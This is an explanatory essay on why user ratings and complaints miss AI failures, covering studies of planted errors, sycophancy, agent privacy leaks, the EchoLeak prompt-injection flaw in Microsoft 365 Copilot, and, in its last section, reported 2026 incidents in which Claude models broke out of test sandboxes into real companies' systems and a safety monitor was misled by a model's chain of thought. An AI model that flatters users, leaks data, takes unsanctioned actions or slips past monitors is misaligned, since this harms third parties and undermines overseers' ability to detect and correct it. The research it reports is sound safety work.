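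Automated tests can make a hidden fault visible. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course in which the AI assistant's correct code was often secretly replaced with a slightly faulty version. The students could run tests that showed them a case where the code failed. They often fixed these planted bugs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than it did with faults that came from their own prompts. Because students had these tests, the study can't show how many would have noticed the bugs unaided.

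### Medical and factual answers with known errors

Even doctors, who know more about medicines than most people who ask a chatbot about them, don't always catch its mistakes. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The difference in scores measures how much the errors harmed the doctors' reasoning, not what share of the errors they caught.

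An experiment with mammograms comes closer to measuring a detection rate and also shows how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

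| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to reach the right rating, but they still got more than half wrong. A radiologist who gave a wrong rating didn't necessarily accept the suggestion, and may have chosen a different wrong category instead. Reading an X-ray is also different from reading a chatbot's prose, which offers more chances to check the reasoning but can be more persuasive.

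Oversight by specialists looks better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of a medical AI system called AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses and often described them as mild. The researchers write that cardiologists identify hallucinations most of the time, and that doctor and AI together made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

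People without medical training have much less knowledge to help them spot errors in medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who did not know where the answers came from rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers written by doctors. They also said they would be willing to act on the inaccurate answers.

People do much better when they are looking for errors they can recognise. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) had 27 people judge whether AI-written content contained a hallucination, and they were right in 84% of trials. That figure includes true statements they correctly accepted, so it isn't a detection rate. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed AI answers to scholarly questions. All ten pointed out some kind of incorrect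 answer before seeing the researchers' list of error types, and the list did not lead them to find notably more.

But an ordinary user is trying to get something done and hasn't been told to look for mistakes, so detection in everyday use is probably lower than in these experiments. Training on user approval may lower it further by making wrong answers more convincing. The 4% in the invented example is lower than most of the experimental results, but none of them rules it out for hard errors in everyday use. In Virk and Liu's study, some flaws had a detection rate of zero even among people paid to look.

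People also notice some kinds of error more often than others. In the comments analysed in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students mostly complained of invented citations and facts. The paper suggests that these complaints may dominate because such errors are easier to detect than flawed reasoning, which takes knowledge of the subject to spot. A developer who set priorities by such comments would work on fake references first, and might leave bad arguments with genuine references until much later.

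### The missing figure for rudeness

Testing the hypothesis that complaints favour work on tone requires comparing how often errors and rudeness are detected, but none of these studies measures how often people or automatic filters detect overt toxicity. Potts and Sudhof left explicit and adversarial conversations out of their first study and used only the non-toxic part of WildChat for their second. The 90% and 60% detection rates for rude replies in the earlier examples are therefore still assumptions, though plausible ones.

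Researchers could settle much of this by planting rude replies and wrong answers in similar conversations, counting how many people objected to each, and then asking those who said nothing whether they had noticed anything wrong.

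## Why users rate sycophantic answers as good ones

Users often give a wrong answer about a medicine the same rating they would give the right one, because they can't tell the two apart. They may rate a sycophantic answer higher than an honest one, and a company that judges answers by user approval then counts the failure as a success.

### The cost of being frank

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people a week ask an assistant about a quarrel that was mostly their own fault. If the assistant takes their side, 300 of them click thumbs-up and 50 click thumbs-down. If it tactfully tells them they should apologise, 200 click thumbs-up and 100 click thumbs-down. A team that makes the assistant frank prevents 10,000 failures a week, but it sees thumbs-up clicks fall by a third and thumbs-down clicks double.

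When a team corrects an ordinary error, complaints usually fall or stay level, because few people object to a right answer. Here 1% of users object to the frank answer and only 0.5% to the flattering one, so complaints rise when the team removes the flattery. A team that goes by complaints therefore has a reason to bring it back. In the formula for reports, this has the same effect as a detection rate of minus 0.5%, although a real detection rate can't be negative.

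### Advice about personal conflicts

Real users seem to prefer an assistant that takes their side, at least over one that condemns them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often assistants take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer. On average, 11 models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. In one example from the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable.

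They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

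People who chatted with the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, although nobody checked whether they did use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to repair fell by 21–28% and quality ratings rose by 9–15%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattering advice.

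Few participants seem to have recognised the flattery. Cheng and colleagues searched the participants' written comments and found that 7% of people in the sycophantic condition described the AI as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% in the critical condition, which was not a significant difference. These figures include only people who raised the subject themselves. Participants may have missed the flattery partly because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and omissions are hard to notice. The marketing staff who reviewed AI-written sales analyses had the same difficulty.

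Ratings were also a poor guide to how much the advice influenced people. In one experiment, participants rated the same replies lower when researchers presented them as coming from an AI rather than a person, but the replies affected their judgment just as much.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared a flattering AI with a disapproving one, so the 9% may partly reflect how much people dislike being criticized. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of conflict, and the critical chatbot took the same stance whatever the person had done. A participant who had behaved well had good reason to rate it low. The imagined disputes are less open to this objection, because there the critical reply at least matched the forum's verdict. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

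In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

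In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel good about themselves, but not for practical information. A thumbs-up button combines these judgments into one rating, so a company can't tell whether the user found the answer useful or kind.

### Accuracy and approval

Taking someone's side in a quarrel is partly a matter of opinion, so it is weak evidence about whether approval follows accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both approval and accuracy. They used one model, GPT-5.4-mini, in its default form and with three sets of extra instructions. An "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully when appropriate. A mildly sycophantic version had to be supportive and criticise only gently, and a very sycophantic version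 had to put agreement ahead of the facts.

To test accuracy under pressure, the researchers asked each version factual questions and then repeatedly challenged its answers, as a user with a mistaken belief might. They also gave each version a standard test of general knowledge without this pressure. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one version and rated it on five-point scales. The table shows how each version's ratings differed from those of the objective version, after statistical adjustment.

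| Version | Accuracy under pressure | General knowledge | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 54.3% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Very sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also trusted the objective version less than the default, rating it 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26. Accuracy under pressure was 22 percentage points lower with the default than with the objective version, but approval was higher. Accuracy was another 51 points lower with the very sycophantic version, yet none of its ratings differed significantly from the default's. A company that started from the default could therefore lose approval by making its assistant more reliable, but see no change in approval if it made the assistant far less reliable. The groups had only about 50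 people each, so the experiment could have missed modest differences between the default and the sycophantic versions.

The default had little room to become more agreeable. On three sets of questions where the user stated an opinion, its answers matched that opinion 72–80% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the user's views would average about 50%.

Naveed and Fain avoid concluding that people prefer wrong answers. The participants who rated the answers were discussing policy and never saw the factual errors, which came from a different test. The instructions also changed tone and agreement at the same time. If the objective version was brusque, its low score for respect reflects a real fault, and a more tactful version might have stayed accurate without losing ratings.

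The experiments also showed less harm than one might expect from the accuracy scores. People changed their opinion in about 37% of the discussions, with no detectable difference between versions. Another 198 people wrote two emails each and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. Their writing improved by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and the final quality did not detectably differ between versions, though the emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference. But in the discussions, people lost confidence in their opinion more often with the objective version (13.9% of the time) than with the default (3.6%). Losing confidence can help people who were too sure, but they are unlikely to experience it as helpful.

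### How much flattery people want

Companies that follow user approval would make their assistants steadily more sycophantic if more flattery kept pleasing users more. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave each of about 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided at once or talked to a chatbot first. One chatbot imitated the style of ordinary consumer products, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

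The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic: on average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less keen to use it again. Even the ordinary chatbot's slanted advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to drive people further apart. One explanation Conlon and Schwardmann offer is that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still take in the information.

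These results fit those of Cheng and Ibrahim if approval rises as an assistant goes from critical to agreeable, then levels off or falls as it becomes more agreeable still. The comparison is rough, because choosing how much to invest is less personal than deciding whether to apologise to a sister. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already offer about as much validation as users want. When they sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, the newer ones were no more sycophantic than the older ones.

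If they are right, a company that follows user approval won't end up with ever more extreme flattery, but it will have difficulty reducing the flattery it already has. Their experiment did not include a less sycophantic chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have preferred one. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, however, the objective version lost approval.

### What users notice and dislike

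People do object to some forms of sycophancy, as they did to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but not to all of them. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked people to read other users' conversations with chatbots and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The readers could easily tell highly sycophantic chatbots from challenging ones. Their ratings formed three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers thought worse of obsequious chatbots and better of excited ones, but uncritical agreement had no such clear effect on their opinion.

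*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment in which a chatbot that adapted its views to the user's gained trust if its tone was neutral and lost it if it also paid compliments. A company that reduced sycophancy by responding to complaints might therefore remove the compliments and leave the chatbot's tendency to agree. Its ratings would improve, but the chatbot would still tell the café owner with no customers within walking distance that the plan was sound.

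Complaints on Reddit partly fit this pattern. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined posts and comments in a large ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Many users were irritated by answers that opened with praise for the question. Others had noticed the deeper problem, that ChatGPT agreed too readily, but often by testing for it. One proposed deliberately weak business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and some put the same question to a rival assistant or retold a story from another person's side. Someone who simply wants advice has little reason to run such tests.

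Without such tests, people can use both a sycophantic assistant and a franker one without recognizing how they differ. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices tried both kinds of chatbot on technical problems. Half noticed no difference, and another five attributed it to something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Even so, participants felt they had made more progress with the less sycophantic chatbot. Asking users about their progress may be more informative than asking for a general rating, though 24 people are too few to be sure.

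An early experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), even found that people given a sycophantic language model trusted it less than people given the standard version. The difference showed both in what they said and in whether they chose to keep using the model. Participants could check whether its output was accurate, which people asking for advice about a quarrel generally can't do.

### Ratings of real conversations

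In experiments, people talk to a chatbot about an assigned topic, so it is useful to know what users approve of when they choose the subject. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment. It is broader than sycophancy and includes cases such as letting the assistant write every message to a romantic partner, but sycophantic validation was the most common way a conversation risked distorting someone's beliefs. In some severe cases, Claude agreed with users that everyday coincidences were proof of a conspiracy against them.

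AI judges searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to values and actions were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk to beliefs, values or actions had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. This doesn't prove that the risky behaviour caused the approval, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The data also include only users who chose to leave a rating, and each rating covers a whole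 conversation. But if users found the behaviour off-putting, the ratings should have been lower.

The pattern changed in some of the conversations with signs of actual harm. Ratings were well below average where people had acted against their own values or made judgments that didn't reflect them. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". This suggests that people object once they see the consequences. However, the evidence is partly circular, because Sharma and colleagues often recognised these harms by the regret users expressed, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude would not have been counted.

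Users who had come to believe something false gave above-average ratings. Most of those Sharma and colleagues describe kept believing it, even after it led them to end relationships or lose money.

A company need not use raw user ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The preference model didn't favour such answers, as the thumbs-up clicks suggest users do, but it also gave developers little help in avoiding them.

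### When validation is what someone needs

A preference for validation isn't always a mistake. Someone whose mother has just died may want comfort, and an assistant that offers it without saying anything false has done well. Noshin and colleagues found that people living with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies and valued the support. Such validation falls outside the definition of sycophancy because it doesn't make the answer less accurate or the advice worse. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else's judgment, which isn't always harmful.

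The same reply can help one person and harm another, though. One user in the Reddit study had health anxiety and asked ChatGPT for figures about illnesses. ChatGPT supplied them without question, which the user said made the anxiety worse. A rating system that records both people as satisfied can't distinguish the person helped from the person harmed, and neither can a rule that makes the assistant less affirming with everyone.

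Users may also keep approving of a sycophantic chatbot as its benefits fade. In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either use no chatbot or talk to one of three about personal matters every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, and found the conversations more helpful. But by the end they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect is small, and they spent no less time with others. A company that asked for a rating after each chat would have recorded only the improvement.

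One way to tell good validation from bad is to ask whether the person would still approve if they knew what the answer had left out. The bereaved user probably would, while someone who lost a friend by refusing to apologise might not. A company could approximate this test by asking for a second rating after the outcome is known. That would identify some of the messages people regretted sending, but it would be less likely to detect cases where Claude confirmed a conspiracy, since users who still believe in it may give the conversation a thumbs-up both times.

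## Whether people notice when an AI system leaks private data

When an assistant leaks private information, the person harmed may never see the message, and the user who does see it may like it. By contrast, a user who gets a wrong or flattering answer can at least see that answer.

### What counts as a leak

According to Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004), sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the situation the information came from. This differs from the common view of privacy as secrecy, in which some facts are private and the rest are free to share. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the five things that describe any transfer of information: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or for one particular purpose.

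Changing one of the five factors can turn a proper disclosure into a leak. In the earlier example, an assistant told a woman's manager that she was at a fertility clinic. Few people would object if it had told her doctor the same thing. A filter that looks for sensitive words can't tell these two messages apart.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated office. A recruiting coordinator asks an AI agent, an assistant that carries out tasks in other software, to email an engineering manager about the progress of some job applicants. The agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reads the files and writes the update. The email includes a note from one applicant's background check about a 2017 misdemeanour, which the manager isn't authorised to see.

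If this happened in a real office, probably nobody would complain. The applicant, like the woman at the clinic, won't see the message. The coordinator wanted a complete update and got one, and the manager may be glad of the extra information. The coordinator may not even read the email, because agents work through tool calls (commands to other programs), and her chat window may show only a line confirming that the update has gone out.

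### How 300 people judged a leaking message

Users might still catch leaks if they checked each message before it went out. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested this with 300 US adults. Each participant got one of six situations, such as updating colleagues on Slack about their life, answering their mother's question about work, or posting on Facebook as a therapist about a patient's recovery. They first wrote the message themselves, using made-up data such as calendar entries and earlier messages. Then they read an AI agent's version, which gave away private details, and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The researchers did not mention privacy before participants answered.

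Afterwards, the researchers pointed out each private detail, explained whom it concerned and who would receive it, and asked participants how harmful it would be to share. This let them judge every message by the participant's own standards. On average, participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the details that they later rated as harmful. But 48.0% of participants preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. The average would have risen to 55.0% if all of them had let the agent send its version, and to 38.4% if only those who strictly preferred that version had done so.

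Only 28.3% of participants chose their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. A further 20% chose their own draft without mentioning privacy, often because it sounded more like them, so they avoided the leak largely by chance. Another 21.3% accepted the agent's message but rated some of its details as harmful after the researchers pointed them out. More than half of this group had liked the message's detail. A leak can therefore win approval, as flattery can, because the private details make the message seem more thorough.

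About 216 participants eventually judged something in the agent's message to be harmful, and 85 of them had already rejected the message on privacy grounds, which gives a rough detection rate of 39%. The true rate in everyday use could be lower, because participants had just written their own version and were comparing the two, whereas someone clearing an inbox may only glance at a draft. It could also be higher, because some participants may have noticed the leak without mentioning it, and asking people how harmful a detail is encourages them to find some harm in it. People also have less at stake when the secrets are made up.

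The study can't show how often agents leak, because Zhang and colleagues picked situations in which the agent had revealed every sensitive item. The agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Since nobody mentioned privacy until after the choice, people might do better if an app reminded them to check for private details.

Still, 63.7% of participants said they would rather review an agent's message than let it go out automatically, and companies offer this review as a safeguard. Review protects other people's information even less, because participants tended to rate it as less harmful to share than their own. One participant playing a therapist wrote a draft that named the patient and exaggerated how long the patient had been sober.

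People also disagree about what counts as a leak, even when they are looking for one. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people marked whether agents' messages leaked sensitive information. Two people judging the same message agreed 78.4% of the time (kappa = 0.56). Some leaks probably go unreported because the user saw the detail and thought it was fine to share.

### How often current agents leak

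Guo and colleagues tested eight recent models, some in more than one agent program (the software that connects a model to email, calendars and so on). The 936 tasks were ordinary office and personal errands in which the agent came across information it should not pass on. This table shows some of the results.

| Model and agent program | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
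|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These figures don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. They also worded the instructions to tempt the agents, for example by asking for a complete account in the words of the original documents, but never asked for the private details themselves. The comparison between agents is more informative. The agent program matters as well as the model, since Claude Opus 5 leaked on 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw.

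In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) found a similar spread in leak rates among 15 slightly older agents, from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an average of 67.9%. They too searched for difficult cases and warn against reading the rates as estimates of real-world risk. A low rate can also mean that an agent did less work. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of cases, but it refused or deflected 41.9%.

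Longer conversations give agents more chances to leak private data. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, had pairs of agents talk to each other and found that leakage rose up to threefold when conversations went from one turn to six, though they tested only older open-weight models.

Newer models don't reliably leak less. Fu and colleagues gave several generations of OpenAI models the same simulated office tasks and counted the cases in which each revealed at least one sensitive item. The rate was 21.3% for GPT-4o, 25.9% for GPT-4.1, 32.2% for o3 and 27.8% for GPT-5. With only about 125 cases, some of these differences may be due to chance, and GPT-4o passed on less of the information the recipient needed. In a test by Guo and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash leaked on 93.7% of tasks and its successor on 94.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 were tested differently, so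 their results can't be used to judge whether Anthropic's models have improved.

Developers could reduce these leaks if they measured them. Goel and Gurevych tried three sets of extra instructions on three models. One set required the agent to name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing. In cases the agents did not refuse, the average leak rate fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%. The agents also included the necessary information more often.

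The rates above all come from simulations. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, instead studied agents that real people had connected to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts and their owners can only watch. In Moltbook's first week, early in 2026, 34.6% of 10,659 agents posted at least one private detail about their owner that was not in the agent's public profile. One wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts. Most of the details were fairly mild, such as the owner's line of work, but 4.0% of agents revealed something about the owner's finances and 1.0% something about the owner's health.

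Luo and colleagues found these posts by having a language model read all 44,588, rather than by relying on owners' complaints. They checked a sample of the flagged posts by hand, and 12% were not leaks. Some owners may have wanted their agents to share such things, but this is less likely because nearly half of the flagged posts were negative or mocking about the owner.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

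The agents in these studies leaked data through poor judgment, but an outsider can also trick an assistant into leaking it. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to do this to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's emails and documents. As SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains, an attacker could send an email containing instructions that Copilot might follow when the recipient later asked it an ordinary question. The recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the flaw could have exposed anything Copilot was working with at the time, including the whole chat history.

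Microsoft learned of the flaw from Aim Security, not from a user's complaint. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that the company took nearly five months to fix it, partly because engineers found further weaknesses in May. INCIBE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives it a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw, so there may have been no victims to complain. But even if an attacker had used it, there could easily have been no complaints, because the victim would probably have seen only an answer to their question.

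### What complaints reveal about leaks

Complaints can alert engineers to a leak, especially when users will see their own information in the output, such as a draft post that mentions their money troubles. Zhang and colleagues found that participants rated leaks of their own personal information as more harmful than leaks of other people's, and agreed more about leaks of their own.

For the same reason, complaint counts underrepresent leaks about third parties and leaks of everyday details that few people think of as secret. Agents already protect the most recognisable secrets better. In the test by Guo and colleagues, they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they should have protected, but 84.7% of the personal preferences. This may be because developers have concentrated on the leaks that people notice, but card numbers are also easier for a model to recognise as private and seldom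 help with the task.

Complaints are also a poor way to compare two agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked private data on nearly three times as many tasks as Claude Opus 5 but completed slightly more tasks. Users who judge an agent by whether it completes the task would have no reason to prefer the one that leaks less.

Complaints about leaks can fall because people notice fewer leaks, just as complaints about errors can fall because the errors sound more certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant writes 10,000 messages a month that contain something private. Users review 3,000 of them before they go out. They spot the problem in 40%, which is close to the estimate from Zhang and colleagues' study, and correct those 1,200 messages. One in ten of these users complains, so the company gets 120 complaints, and 8,800 leaks reach their recipients.

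The company then lets the assistant send messages without asking first. Users later read 500 of the messages that leak data, notice the problem in 200 and send 20 complaints. All 10,000 leaks now reach their recipients, but complaints have fallen by five-sixths.

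## Misconduct that only a deliberate search finds

A user who reviews an AI agent's messages can catch some leaks before they go out. When an agent works alone for a day on a test run by its own developer, no user is there to catch misconduct, and the people it harms don't know the test exists. The transcript of the agent's reasoning and actions may record the misconduct in full, but someone has to read it to find out.

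Serious misconduct can also go unseen because a model recognises tests, behaves well during them and behaves badly elsewhere. Unlike misconduct missed because nobody read the transcripts, this failure is strategic, since the model's own conduct keeps it out of the numbers. A company can fix the first problem by reading the transcripts, but if the model recognised the tests, reading more test transcripts only adds to a misleadingly good score.

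### Break-ins that went unnoticed for months

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic started checking whether its own tests had had similar failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents within a day.

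All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company of the same name online and broke into its systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

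Anthropic dates the earliest activity to April, so it went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. The affected organisations had not detected the break-ins. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package within about an hour, but the removal did not alert Anthropic.

The July search had also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting material for an outside investigation. They contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, which nobody had noticed for about seven months. In September Anthropic reported that it had since widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

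The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar misconduct much faster. It had deliberately given the agents it was testing internet access. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, says the activity began on 25 July and counts 19 instances in 122 attempts. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

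Even there, network traffic exposed the agents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says of the summer's incidents, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

### What the existing checks had missed

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it announced that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. None of its pre-release tests had combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed evidence about whether the environment was real.

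A clean score on one kind of misconduct is weak evidence that a model will avoid another kind. UK AISI tested whether models working as research assistants would continue sabotage already under way. Opus 4.7 never actively did so, yet it was the model that attacked a real company in four runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The incidents found in July involved six runs out of 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a random 10% sample about a 47% chance.

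Even a monitor given the right transcript might have missed the misconduct. Anthropic later ran one of its existing monitors, an AI judge that looks for sabotage and unusual recklessness, on the three July incidents. The judge flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. It was misled by Mythos 5's chain of thought (the reasoning the model produces before acting), which repeatedly said that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the judge flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions.

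A decision during Mythos 5's training shows how silent failures can be given less weight than qualities people notice. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. The first was trained on tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, Anthropic expected users to agree, and it became Mythos 5.

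Anthropic now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misconduct. In a later experiment, it continued training from a halfway point with a wider set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of how badly it rationalised breaking rules, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Employees trying out the two versions could easily see the extra clarifying questions, which were annoying, but they had little chance of seeing what either version would do after many hours on an impossible task.

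Before the search, the absence of known incidents had counted as evidence of safety. In March 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misconduct was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a stranger's machine that January, but nobody knew yet. This doesn't contradict METR, which was writing about the released model, but it shows that a lack of known incidents can be weak evidence of safety. METR itself suspected that some misbehaviour remained undetected.

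After the disclosures, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty following the incidents.

### Whether Claude concealed anything

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in any of the four cases, and no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise. The break-ins went unnoticed because nobody had searched the transcripts for them, although the evidence was there.

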